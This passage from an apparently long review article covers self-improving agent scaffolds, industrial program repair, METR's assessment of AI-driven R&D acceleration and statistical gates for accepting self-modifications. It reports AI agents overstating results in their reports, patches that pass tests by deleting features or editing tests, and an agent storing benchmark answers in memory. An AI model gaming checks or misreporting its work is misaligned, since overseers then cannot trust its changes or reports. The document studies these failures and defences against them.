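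Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, suggest a way to tell whether a failure comes from the scaffold or the model. If the model works out the right fix but an editing tool rejects it, the problem is in the scaffold. If the tools work and every attempt still fails because of the model's reasoning, rewriting the scaffold is a waste of effort.

The goal in the games was also different. The agent adapted its scaffold to one game and then kept playing that game, so a trick that worked nowhere else still counted as a success. Overfitting is a problem only when a scaffold is selected on one task and used on another. This can't be the whole explanation, because adapting the scaffold to each Terminal-Bench task did not beat repeated attempts either. The room for improvement and the quality of the feedback must also have mattered.

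The game results show that an agent can usefully extend its own scaffold while it works, but not that it gets better at doing so. The experiments compared fixed scaffolds with editable ones and didn't test whether later versions of the agent were better than earlier ones at improving the scaffold.

### Limiting the edits

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, tried to prevent evolution from overfitting in the first place. Their system restricts both the changes that a language model may propose and the ones that it keeps. The number of separate edits in one proposal falls over the course of a run of T rounds:

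edits allowed in round t = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × ½(1 + cos(πt/T))

For example, if the limit on edits per proposal falls from six to two over a run, a proposal could contain up to four edits halfway through. Large proposals early on can introduce new mechanisms, and having fewer edits later makes it easier to see which one changed the score.

Before testing a proposal, the system has the same language model review it as a critic and reject any edit that contains names, answers or special rules from the evolve set. Reviewing first prevents these edits from getting inflated scores that could influence later proposals. A new version must also score no lower than the best so far, minus an allowance for noise, which the researchers estimate by running the original scaffold repeatedly. If it uses more tokens, its gain must be large enough to justify the extra tokens. The system also marks for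 deletion the parts of the scaffold that have stopped producing gains.

With Claude Opus 4.8, RRSI raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the benchmark used to evolve the scaffold, from 74.2 to 80.2 percent. The same scaffold raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 82.0 to 83.8 percent, a gain less than a third as large and equal to only nine of the benchmark's 500 tasks. But there was little room for a larger gain, since OpenAI's audit implies that the highest fair score on SWE-bench Verified is about 84 percent.

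Xia and colleagues made a more informative comparison, using office work. They ran RRSI and four rival methods on 120 legal tasks, giving each method the same starting scaffold and the same number of proposals. They then tested the resulting scaffolds on 40 more legal tasks and on three other benchmarks of professional work.

| Method | Evolve set | New legal tasks | Average of three other benchmarks |
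|---|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

All five methods did better on new legal tasks, including AHE, which had gained nothing on new Terminal-Bench tasks. On the other benchmarks, two methods scored below the original scaffold and one matched it. RRSI gained the most outside the evolve set, even though its scaffold had the lowest evolve-set score of the five.

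Without any of the restrictions, evolution produced a scaffold that scored 92.8 on the evolve set but only 40.3 on the other benchmarks. It used 3.80 million tokens per attempt, compared with 2.42 million for RRSI's scaffold and 1.56 million for the original. RRSI's scaffold thus uses about 55 percent more tokens than the original, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that some of its gain comes from this extra computation. They did not compare it with repeated attempts using the same amount of computation, so they have not fully answered the objection from the Terminal-Bench experiment.

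Shah and Kathrotia also found, in experiments on SWE-bench Lite, that changing one part of the scaffold at a time and checking each change worked better than rewriting the whole scaffold, and used far fewer tokens. They note that manual maintenance has similar problems, since audits of human-maintained scaffolds have found that new releases often stall or break earlier tasks.

Despite its name, Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement (RRSI) does not test whether the improver gets better at making improvements. The model that proposes edits keeps a record of what has worked, but it does not run on the scaffold it is editing, so Shah and Kathrotia class RRSI as a system with an external editor. RRSI produced a better solver, but people devised the restrictions responsible for the improvement.

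### Evolution without task scores

If selecting by score causes overfitting, one remedy is to stop doing so. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, tested this with a system called ELITE. In each round, a language model analyzes the agent's code and proposes seven improvements, and the system implements each one in a separate copy of the agent. Fixed checks discard copies that don't compile, lack a required function or change forbidden files.

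The model then reads the remaining copies, selects compatible mechanisms, and combines them in a single new version. This version replaces the old one only if it passes stricter checks, including a brief test run of its main functions. ELITE never runs the new versions on benchmark tasks during evolution.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. All three started from the same agent and ran on the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model. The other two systems used 60 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro to guide their searches. The scores are averages of three runs.

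| | Starting agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (60 tasks) | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Hours of evolution | – | 43.2 | 15.7 | 4.9 |
| Estimated cost | – | $45 | $30 | $8 |

ELITE came within 3 points of the score-driven systems on the tasks those systems had used for selection, and did clearly better on both of the other benchmarks. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, it was 3 to 4 points behind on SWE-Bench Pro and again ahead on the others, though the score-driven systems had only one run each.

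A large gain on the evolve set and a small one elsewhere do not prove overfitting, because benchmarks may differ in how much a better scaffold helps. The two rivals gained 27 and 28 points on their own tasks and almost nothing elsewhere. But ELITE also gained far more on SWE-Bench Pro than on the other two benchmarks, and it could not have overfitted to scores it never received. The starting scaffold must have been particularly badly suited to SWE-Bench Pro. The stronger evidence of overfitting is that ELITE did better than its rivals elsewhere, despite gaining slightly less on the tasks the rivals used for selection.

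Selection by tests matters most when good proposals are rare. GenProg needed it because nearly all its random edits were useless. ELITE's proposals were much better. In one run that Ren and colleagues examined afterwards, six of the seven copies in the first successful round scored between 76.7 and 83.3 percent, compared with 60 percent for their parent. The seventh scored 3.3 percent. Choosing a copy without testing would probably have improved the agent, but it could have made it much worse.

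ELITE also depends heavily on the tests it does run. When Ren and colleagues removed them, the average score over the three benchmarks fell from 76.1 to 52.0 percent, below the starting agent's 62.7. These tests check whether an agent works at all, while a model judges how well it performs by reading its code.

Scores are still useful. In a variant with a single run, the system chose the best of the seven copies by their results on 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks instead of combining them. It scored 91.7 percent on that benchmark, more than any other method in the study, but its scores of 70.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 62.0 percent on Polyglot were lower than ELITE's.

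Performance tests may also become more important as an agent improves. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined, the first accepted version raised the score from 60.0 to 81.7 percent. The next four added only 5 points in total, and two of them lowered the score. With 60 tasks, small drops could be due to chance. Still, the pattern fits the second and third predictions, which are that gains shrink and harmful changes become more common once the easy improvements are gone. ELITE has no way to reject a version that works but performs slightly worse.

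Gains don't always come so early. In a run that started from mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, and used the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5, the first accepted version raised the SWE-Bench Pro score only from 71.7 to 73.3 percent. The third reached 80.0 percent and the sixth 83.3 percent. The final version also gained 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6 on Polyglot. A stronger model that starts from a better scaffold may find improvements more gradually, though this was a single run.

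Ren and colleagues judged the new versions by the tasks they solved, so ELITE's results are again mainly about solvers. The log of the DeepSeek run contains slight evidence about the improver. Five of its ten rounds, including three of the last four, produced no new version, either because the model did not assemble a usable set of proposals or because the combined version failed the checks. If the agent had been getting much better at changing itself, failures would probably have become rarer, unless the changes were getting harder at the same rate.

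## Observations from companies and AI laboratories

A bad version of ELITE or the Darwin Gödel Machine wastes some of its developers' computing time. When a company puts a generated change into a product, the change also affects its customers, and companies began by using automated repair on faults that are unusually easy to detect.

### Repair in companies

Facebook's SapFix was the first end-to-end repair tool in industrial use, according to *Program Repair* (2022), a survey of the field. The tool watched for failing tests, reproduced each failure and searched for a patch. *A Survey of Learning-based Automated Program Repair* (2023) reports that Facebook ran it on six production systems with tens of millions of lines of code.

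According to *Sorald* (2021), SapFix could make a patch by trying small edits, applying a template for a common fix, or restoring the previous version of the code. It dealt with null pointer errors, which occur when a program tries to use an object that doesn't exist. The resulting crash is easy to detect, but a patch can stop it by merely skipping the line that crashes, much as GenProg passed tests by deleting features. Restoring the old version is safer because developers know how it behaves, but it discards whatever the new code was meant to add. The size of the deployment suggests that Facebook found SapFix useful, but it doesn't show how many patches were correct.

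By 2025 the company, now called Meta, had an agent that repairs code when tests fail. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes how the agent combines a language model with feedback from test runs and from static analysis, which examines code without running it. Static analysis can catch some mistakes that no test covers. But the agent still uses the failing test to define the bug and to help judge the patch, as GenProg did.

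In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) built a simple agent on Gemini 1.5 Pro and gave it 20 attempts at each of 178 bugs that Google's engineers had already fixed. They then checked by hand whether any patch had the same effect as the engineers' fix.

| Who or what reported the bug | Bugs attempted | A patch passed the tests | A patch matched the engineers' fix |
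|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78 | 20 | 14 |
| Tools that detect memory and similar errors | 50 | 39 | 31 |
| A tool that detects order-dependent tests | 50 | 34 | 12 |
| Total | 178 | 93 | 57 |

For 36 of the 93 bugs with a passing patch, no passing patch matched the engineers' fix. The gap between passing and matching patches was widest for order-dependent tests, which pass only if another test has run first, possibly because the fault can lie in the tests, so the agent may be editing the tests used to check its patch.

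A developer using this agent would probably do worse than the last column suggests, because they would still have to pick the right patch out of as many as 20. But some patches may have been right without matching the existing fix. None could be shipped, since the bugs were already fixed.

The bugs were also easier than usual because Rondon and colleagues left out fixes of 150 lines or more and bugs whose tests required a name that nobody could guess, a fault OpenAI also found in SWE-bench. In a broader sample of Google's bugs, only about 40 percent of the fixes were under 100 lines, compared with almost all of those in SWE-bench. About 60 percent of the reports in SWE-bench contained two or more likely names from the code, which help an agent find the fault, compared with 18 percent of Google's. Current models are much stronger than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but they would face the same differences.

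In the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, teams built systems that had to find and patch security flaws in real C and Java projects without human help. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the systems in the final found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and patched 43, in 45 minutes on average. Each success, such as finding or patching a flaw, cost about $152.

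The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and 6 in C programs. They patched 11 of the Java flaws but, as CyberScoop reported, none of the C flaws. For three of the 11 patches, the teams supplied no input that triggered the flaw, though a security patch normally has to be tested against such an input. DARPA counts every patch that teams provided, whether or not the projects' maintainers merged it. The overall success rate was about the same for real flaws as for planted ones (61 percent), but 18 is a small sample and the results differed sharply between the two languages.

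### How much code Claude writes

AI laboratories use generated code far more widely. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports Anthropic's May 2026 statement that Claude had written 80 percent of the code merged at the company. Merged code has been accepted into the company's own software, which is a step beyond passing a benchmark. But the figure doesn't measure who decided what to build or whether the code was any good.

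Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this implies for research, while noting that some colleagues disagreed. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, and code output has grown by a factor M while their other work has not sped up, a standard economic model gives

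increase in a researcher's output = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, researchers would get 2.8 times as much done. If other work were a strict bottleneck, as in Amdahl's law, they would have had no use for more than twice as much code. Kwa therefore takes the eightfold increase in code as evidence against such a bottleneck.

That argument fails if much of the new code is useless or padded. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for this reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4. With that adjustment, a version of the model in which AI helps less with important code gives a gain of 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

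Kwa also mentions code that people would never have bothered to write by hand, such as code to redo all of a project's statistics for a single check. In long runs of genetic programming, the evolved programs kept growing enormously while the improvements became tiny. Growth in the volume of code, even over years, therefore doesn't measure how much better the software is.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

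METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at the models that this research produces, rather than at the code. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

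The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen before.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
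| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The figure of 1.4 is the hardest to reconcile with the headline. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case part of the acceleration is only apparent, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. However, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that data from unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

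METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

Readers can't check this 80 percent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material, which Anthropic said could help competitors, includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR also writes that much of the full evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full evidence did not settle the matter.

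Access to the private data did, however, lead METR to conclude that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

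METR measured the pace of a company whose staff use AI, not the pace of an agent rewriting itself. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

### Long tasks and new ideas

Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's latest time horizons in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. It is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year.

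These are mostly software tasks whose answers a program can check. With a success rate of one half, someone or something has to catch the half that fail. If an agent did three such tasks in a row, each depending on the last, it would get all three right only one time in eight. Still, no repair tool before language models came close to this, and Kinniment and colleagues also found progress on tasks that are hard to score.

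Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a better training method, an ability closer to what recursive self-improvement requires (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The target was a recent human-designed method, unknown to the models, in which an AI system teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents could spend thousands of dollars on experiments to find something equally good. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent.

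The agents failed to come up with a good enough idea. Weak checks can't be the main explanation, because the agents had a measurable goal and plenty of feedback. Ahmed and colleagues found the same limit on SWE-bench, even with nearly ideal tests. But the agents also overstated their results in their reports, and a laboratory that accepted changes based on such reports would be screening them very poorly.

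This was a demanding test because the human method was a published success, and most ideas that human researchers try presumably fail too. The test also used only one human method. Two newer models did better without fully matching it, but they had the advantage of already knowing of the method.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) had a similar result. Agents received two research questions from unpublished papers and did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Salvaggio recounts that the agents responded poorly to feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed.

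Agents do better on everyday work, but still fall short of their benchmark scores. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning a research project, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average.

### Why laboratories have not stagnated

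There is no visible sign that laboratories which let AI change their code are improving scores while their software gets worse, although repair research might suggest that this would soon happen. The main reason is probably that the predictions apply to a loop with a fixed set of checks and reachable changes, and a laboratory keeps adding to both.

Human reviewers also check patches. In the earlier example, only 17 percent of the patches that passed the tests were correct. A reviewer who accepts every correct patch and rejects 90 percent of the wrong ones would raise that share to 67 percent. Real reviewers are less reliable, but they catch problems that tests miss, as METR found when maintainers rejected many passing patches. Review may become less effective as the volume of code grows. Reviewers would have eight times as much code to read if output rose eightfold, and Kwa points out that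 researchers who are sped up enough might have no time to read any of it.

Users provide another check. Anthropic's own staff use Claude all day, so a fault that no benchmark covers will eventually annoy someone. In the earlier calculation, use raises r, the chance that a later change removes a given harm, for faults that an evolve set misses. This check works less well for faults that users can't see, such as security holes.

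Laboratories also keep getting new tasks and data. They can replace a benchmark once models have mastered it, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine kept selecting on the same tasks. Hardware also allows changes that editing code cannot achieve. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year, which by itself would increase the effective input to research by about 1.6 times a year.

Some of the measures laboratories use are also hard to overfit. When a model predicts a text word by word, its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. Suppose the loss averages 2, with a standard deviation of 3 from word to word, and a laboratory tests its models on 10 million words they have not seen. The standard error is then 3 / √10,000,000, or about 0.001. By chance, the best of 50 equally good models would appear better than average by about 0.002,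 or 0.1 percent. With 100 pass-or-fail tasks, choosing the best of 50 such models produced an illusory gain of 11 points.

Neighbouring words are not independent, so the real error is larger than an estimate that assumes they are, but more test text is easy to get. A model can't get a low loss by deleting a feature, though it can by having seen the test text in training. A model that predicts text well is also not necessarily useful or honest. Training speed, which AlphaEvolve improved, is similarly hard to fake if engineers measure it on real chips.

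None of this makes METR's estimate more reliable, because it is based on benchmark scores rather than loss. Bot Mutiny notes that models are approaching the maximum score on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks. That would normally make progress look slower than it is, while tuning models to the benchmarks would make it look faster.

Progress can also stay fast while the same effort yields smaller gains, because a laboratory can put in more effort every year. The third prediction is about the gain from a given amount of searching, and a graph of benchmark scores over time doesn't show how much searching went into each score.

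### Will the acceleration feed on itself?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) makes the strongest case that AI will speed up AI research. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. Capabilities depend on both training compute and methods, so if only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace of progress.

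Finding better methods takes both researchers and computers to run experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments stays on its old trend, research labour has to grow by the square of the speedup, so going two to three times faster takes roughly four to nine times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

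Cotra argues that such gains could compound, because better AI makes research faster, which leads to better AI. A crude calculation shows how much depends on the strength of this effect. Suppose that every block of progress as large as last year's makes research m times as fast. The next block takes 1/m years, the one after that 1/m², and so on, so an unlimited number of blocks takes

1/m + 1/m² + 1/m³ + … = 1 / (m − 1) years, for m above 1

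With m = 2, everything happens within a year, which is also when Cotra's naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence. With m = 1.2 it takes five years, and with m = 1 progress continues at a steady pace indefinitely. METR's data give the average pace in two periods, which can show that the pace changed once but not that it will keep changing, so m can't be determined from them.

Believers can also point out that METR saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year, and that informed forecasters have been too cautious. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Repair research matters less to this argument than it would to one about an isolated agent, because a loop that wastes much of its effort on bad changes can still accelerate if that effort grows fast enough.

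Sceptics reply that the measurements cover the tasks AI companies are best at training for. Salvaggio points out that laboratories improve their models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and then measure progress largely on the same kind of problem. Models can get much better at these problems without getting better at choosing a research question or abandoning a bad idea. This is the first prediction on a larger scale, with a whole class of checkable tasks in place of the evolve set. The failures in the two tests of original research fit this prediction.

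AI progress has also accelerated before for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI found a speedup in three of four measures of AI capability and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Another change of method could speed up progress again without any feedback loop.

The sceptics have a strong case against treating benchmark progress as proof of recursive self-improvement, but their case is weaker as a forecast. Much of AI research is engineering with measurable results, such as faster training or lower loss, and an AI system that does only this part could still speed up the rest. Time horizons of a day or more were also out of reach until recently, so a failure in October 2026 may be weak evidence about 2027.

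### Whose progress is it?

The hardest thing to establish is how much of the progress is due to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, challenges METR's estimate of 80 percent. METR ruled out compute for training the final models as the cause, but researchers also use compute to run experiments. A company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

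pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

If compute stayed on its old trend, labour would have to increase 3.5-fold to double the pace. If the company provided 2.5 times as much compute for experiments as that trend implies, labour would need to increase only 1.7-fold. The 2.5 figure is illustrative, not an estimate for Anthropic. Tadepalli concludes that allowing for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

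There may be no single right way to divide the credit between the tool and the people. In the example with the reviewer, the tool produces every correct patch, but without the reviewer most of the accepted patches are wrong. Removing either would ruin the result, so if each is credited with what would be lost without it, the credit adds up to more than 100%. Data from a laboratory that has kept its people can't show what would happen without them, which is the practical question.

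In early 2025, METR ran an experiment that randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI. Open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower. A later trial broke down because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. METR (2026) explains that this probably made the measured speedup too low, since the developers who stayed away are likely to be the ones who gain most from AI. Lower pay also changed who took part, and developers who ran several agents at once could not reliably say how long each task had taken.

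Companies have therefore relied partly on asking their staff. METR (2026) reviewed one such survey, which Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report, and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. The informal reports of a twelvefold speedup at Anthropic are also weak evidence. They may be roughly right, but developers have been wrong before about whether AI was speeding them up at all.

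## Trials of statistical acceptance tests and rollback

Checking a single change to a program should be easier than measuring how much AI speeds up a whole laboratory. Repair researchers have had to automate this check because their tools produce more patches than anyone can read. In one experiment, the tools produced more than 66,000 patches that passed all the tests.

### Tests generated from a trusted program

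People who read the same patch also disagree about whether it is correct. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) describes a patch that three repair tools produced for the same bug in a Java charting library. Arja's developers called it correct, DeepRepair's called it overfitting, and jGenProg's could not decide. A panel of outside engineers also called it overfitting. After discussing it with Ye and colleagues, the DeepRepair and jGenProg teams agreed that it was correct.

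Ye and colleagues tested the alternative that Motwani and colleagues used to judge Java repair tools, which generates tests from the developers' fixed version. A patch fails if its output or error differs from the fixed version's on any of the inputs. Ye and colleagues ran 4.5 million generated tests on 638 patches that came from 14 tools and that researchers had already classified by hand.

The tests rejected 274 of the 381 overfitting patches, or 72 percent. They also rejected 16 of the 257 patches that researchers had called correct. The repair tools' developers confirmed that ten of these were overfitting. The other six were false alarms. In some cases the test generator had chosen inputs that the program was never meant to handle, and in others the fix by the program's developers contained a flaw or an optimisation that a correct patch need not copy. The false alarm rate was 2.3 percent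 across all 257 patches, but 160 of them were identical to the developers' fix and could hardly fail. Among the 97 that differed, the rate was 6 percent.

These are good results for an automatic check, but the method works only if someone has already fixed the bug. That makes it useful for grading repair tools in a study, but not for checking whether an agent's latest change to itself is right.

### What an old version can check

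Without a fixed version, a test generator can still use the current one. Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, tried this with Nopol, which repairs conditions in Java programs by reasoning about the code, much as Angelix does in C. They distinguish incomplete fixes, which leave some wrong behaviour in place, from regressions, which break something that used to work.

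Tests generated from a buggy program's output can expect wrong answers. For marks of 4, 8 and 9 with nothing left out, the original `final_mark` correctly returns 7, so a generated test would expect 7. With the lowest mark left out, it returns 5.67, so a generated test would expect 5.67, and the correct patch would fail because it returns 8.5.

Yu and colleagues therefore add the generated tests one at a time and ask Nopol for a patch that passes them all. If Nopol can't find one within twice the time its first patch took, their system discards the new test, assuming it probably encodes the buggy behavior. In an experiment on 224 Java bugs, the extra tests reduced regressions for 16 of 19 affected bugs and did not break patches that were already correct, but they did little for incomplete fixes.

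More tests generated from the original program could not have shown that correcting the count in `final_mark` is a better patch than deleting line 8. The two patches behave differently only when the lowest mark is left out, and in those cases the original program is always wrong (unless the remaining marks are all zero).

An old version can therefore serve as an oracle for behavior that a change should preserve, but not for behavior it should improve. This check suits parts of an agent's scaffold such as a file-search tool, which should return the same files after an unrelated edit, and the old version could supply thousands of test cases. To judge whether the whole agent has improved, a gate needs task scores and a way to tell whether a higher score reflects a better agent or chance.

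### Betting on a new version

In November 2026, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, introduced TRUST, an acceptance gate that limits errors over a whole run. RRSI allowed for noise with a fixed margin, whereas the evidence that TRUST demands also depends on how many changes the agent has tried and how many the gate has accepted. It controls what they call the false evolution rate:

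false evolution rate = expected value of (accepted changes that lose at least ε) / (all accepted changes)

A loss here means a loss in true ability, not in the measured score, and a run that accepts nothing counts as zero. The main experiments used a tolerance ε of 10 points and a limit of 30 percent on the rate.

In each round, TRUST runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, up to 40 drawn at random from a pool of 200. For each task it computes

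Y = (1 + new score − old score) / 2

so Y is 1 if only the new version succeeds, 0.5 if they do equally well and 0 if only the old one succeeds. A new version that is exactly 10 points worse has an average Y of 0.45.

TRUST then treats the evidence as a gambler's capital. It starts with 1 and repeatedly bets a share η of what it has that the new version is better than this:

new capital = old capital × (1 + η × (Y − 0.45) / 0.45)

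If the new version is at least 10 points worse, Y averages 0.45 or less, so the bets at best break even on average. The chance of ever turning 1 into 100 is therefore at most 1 in 100. This holds no matter when the betting stops, so the capital can be checked after every task and the new version accepted as soon as the capital is high enough.

The capital required is 1/α, where α comes from an error budget that starts at the 30 percent limit:

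α = share of the budget spent this round × budget left × (changes accepted so far + 1)

In the first of 30 rounds, the gate by default spends a thirtieth of the budget, so α is 1/30 × 0.30 × 1, or 0.01, and the capital must reach 100. With half the capital at stake on each task, the results count as follows:

| Result on one task | Y | Capital is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new version succeeds | 1 | 1.611 |
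| Both do equally well | 0.5 | 1.056 |
| Only the old version succeeds | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose the new version does better on 10 tasks, worse on 2 and equally well on 28. The capital is then 1.611¹⁰ × 1.056²⁸ × 0.5², or about 134, and the gate accepts. (TRUST actually averages four bets of different sizes, which gives 137.) In the second round, the remaining budget of 0.29 is spread over 29 rounds. Because the gate accepted the first change, α doubles to 0.02, and a capital of 50 is enough. If the gate had rejected it, the required capital would have stayed at 100.

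A language model can adjust how much of the budget each round uses by reading the proposal before the tasks are run and allocating more to promising ones. Bad judgement wastes the budget but does not break the guarantee. The benefit was small in the one setting where Gao and colleagues measured it. The final score was 44.9 percent with the model and 43.8 percent without it, a difference within the margin of error.

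Most gates are simpler and accept any change that raises the score. In one programming experiment, such a gate accepted an instruction telling the agent to stop once its program would pass the first example in the problem. Of the 40 problems used for selection, four improved, two got worse and the rest stayed the same. The average score rose from 60.5 to 64.5 percent on those problems but fell from 75.1 to 67.0 percent on 300 held-out problems. With the bets in the table, the 40 selection results would have produced a capital of only about 9.

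### What the guarantee leaves out

In the table, a tie increases the capital because a version that is no worse than the old one is acceptable. TRUST therefore tests whether a change avoids a large loss, not whether it is an improvement, and relies on the agent to propose improvements often enough. The results depend on this tolerance for loss. When Gao and colleagues set it to zero, the gate accepted no changes in any of five runs. At 15 points it accepted far more, but 58 percent of the accepted changes brought no improvement.

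The guarantee also allows a slow decline, although none occurred in the experiments. Five accepted changes that each lower the score by 9 points would lower it by 45 points in total, and none would count as false. The loop described earlier, in which every proposal is truly 1 point worse, would have a false evolution rate of zero.

TRUST also corrects for tasks reused from earlier rounds, because the agent has seen feedback on them. It raises the figure of 0.45 by up to 0.01, in proportion to the chance that the next task is reused. Once the agent has used the whole pool, the figure is 0.46, and the results in the worked example would give a capital of 83 instead of 134. If the gate had accepted no earlier changes, it would now reject this one.

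The guarantee rests on the assumption that this correction is large enough. On reused tasks, a version that is truly 10 points worse must still look at least 8 points worse on average, so reuse may hide no more than 2 points of the loss. Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right correction from data. In one setting, they tried several values:

| Correction | Gain on held-out tasks | Accepted changes that did not improve the agent |
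|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 points | 23% |
| 0.01 | 11.6 points | 10% |
| 0.03 | 7.1 points | 0% |
| 0.05 | 2.8 points | 0% |

Their stress test shows how unreliable a gate can become when it reuses the same questions. An agent answered questions that required combining several Wikipedia articles, and the same 20 questions were used both to suggest changes and to select them. The test used the simple gate, which accepts any change that raises the score. The average gain on those 20 questions reached 24.4 points. On 100 unseen questions, the gain peaked at 5.1 points after the first round and fell to −2.2 by the tenth.

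In one of these runs, the agent stored a question about a Lady Gaga remix in its memory, along with the answer. The next time the question came up, the agent retrieved the answer and its score on that question rose from 0 to 1. But the agent also retrieved this memory for other questions containing the word "album". For one about a South Korean band, the memory changed which articles the agent read, so it missed one it needed. On the unseen questions, this change to the agent lowered 13 scores and raised none.

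Gao and colleagues did not run TRUST in the stress test, so the result shows the problem but not whether TRUST solves it. The gap of almost 27 points built up over ten rounds, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2 points that TRUST allows for in a single comparison. But an agent that can store answers could plausibly break the assumption, and a gate that uses only scores on reused tasks cannot detect this.

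### TRUST, PACE and the Statistical Gödel Machine

PACE, an earlier gate from 2026, also uses betting but limits the risk of error for each change separately. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, it allowed a 5 percent chance of accepting any given bad change. If all 30 proposals in a run were bad and the rounds were independent, the chance of accepting at least one could be as high as 79 percent.

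The Statistical Gödel Machine (2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test and limits the chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run. Gao and colleagues set this limit at 50 percent, but the gate has to divide it among all the rounds, which makes the test in each round stricter. The gate accepts a change only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the gain is above zero. With the Hoeffding bound, one of the two formulas they tried, the standard calculation requires a lead of about 32 points on 40 tasks in the first round and 52 points in the last.

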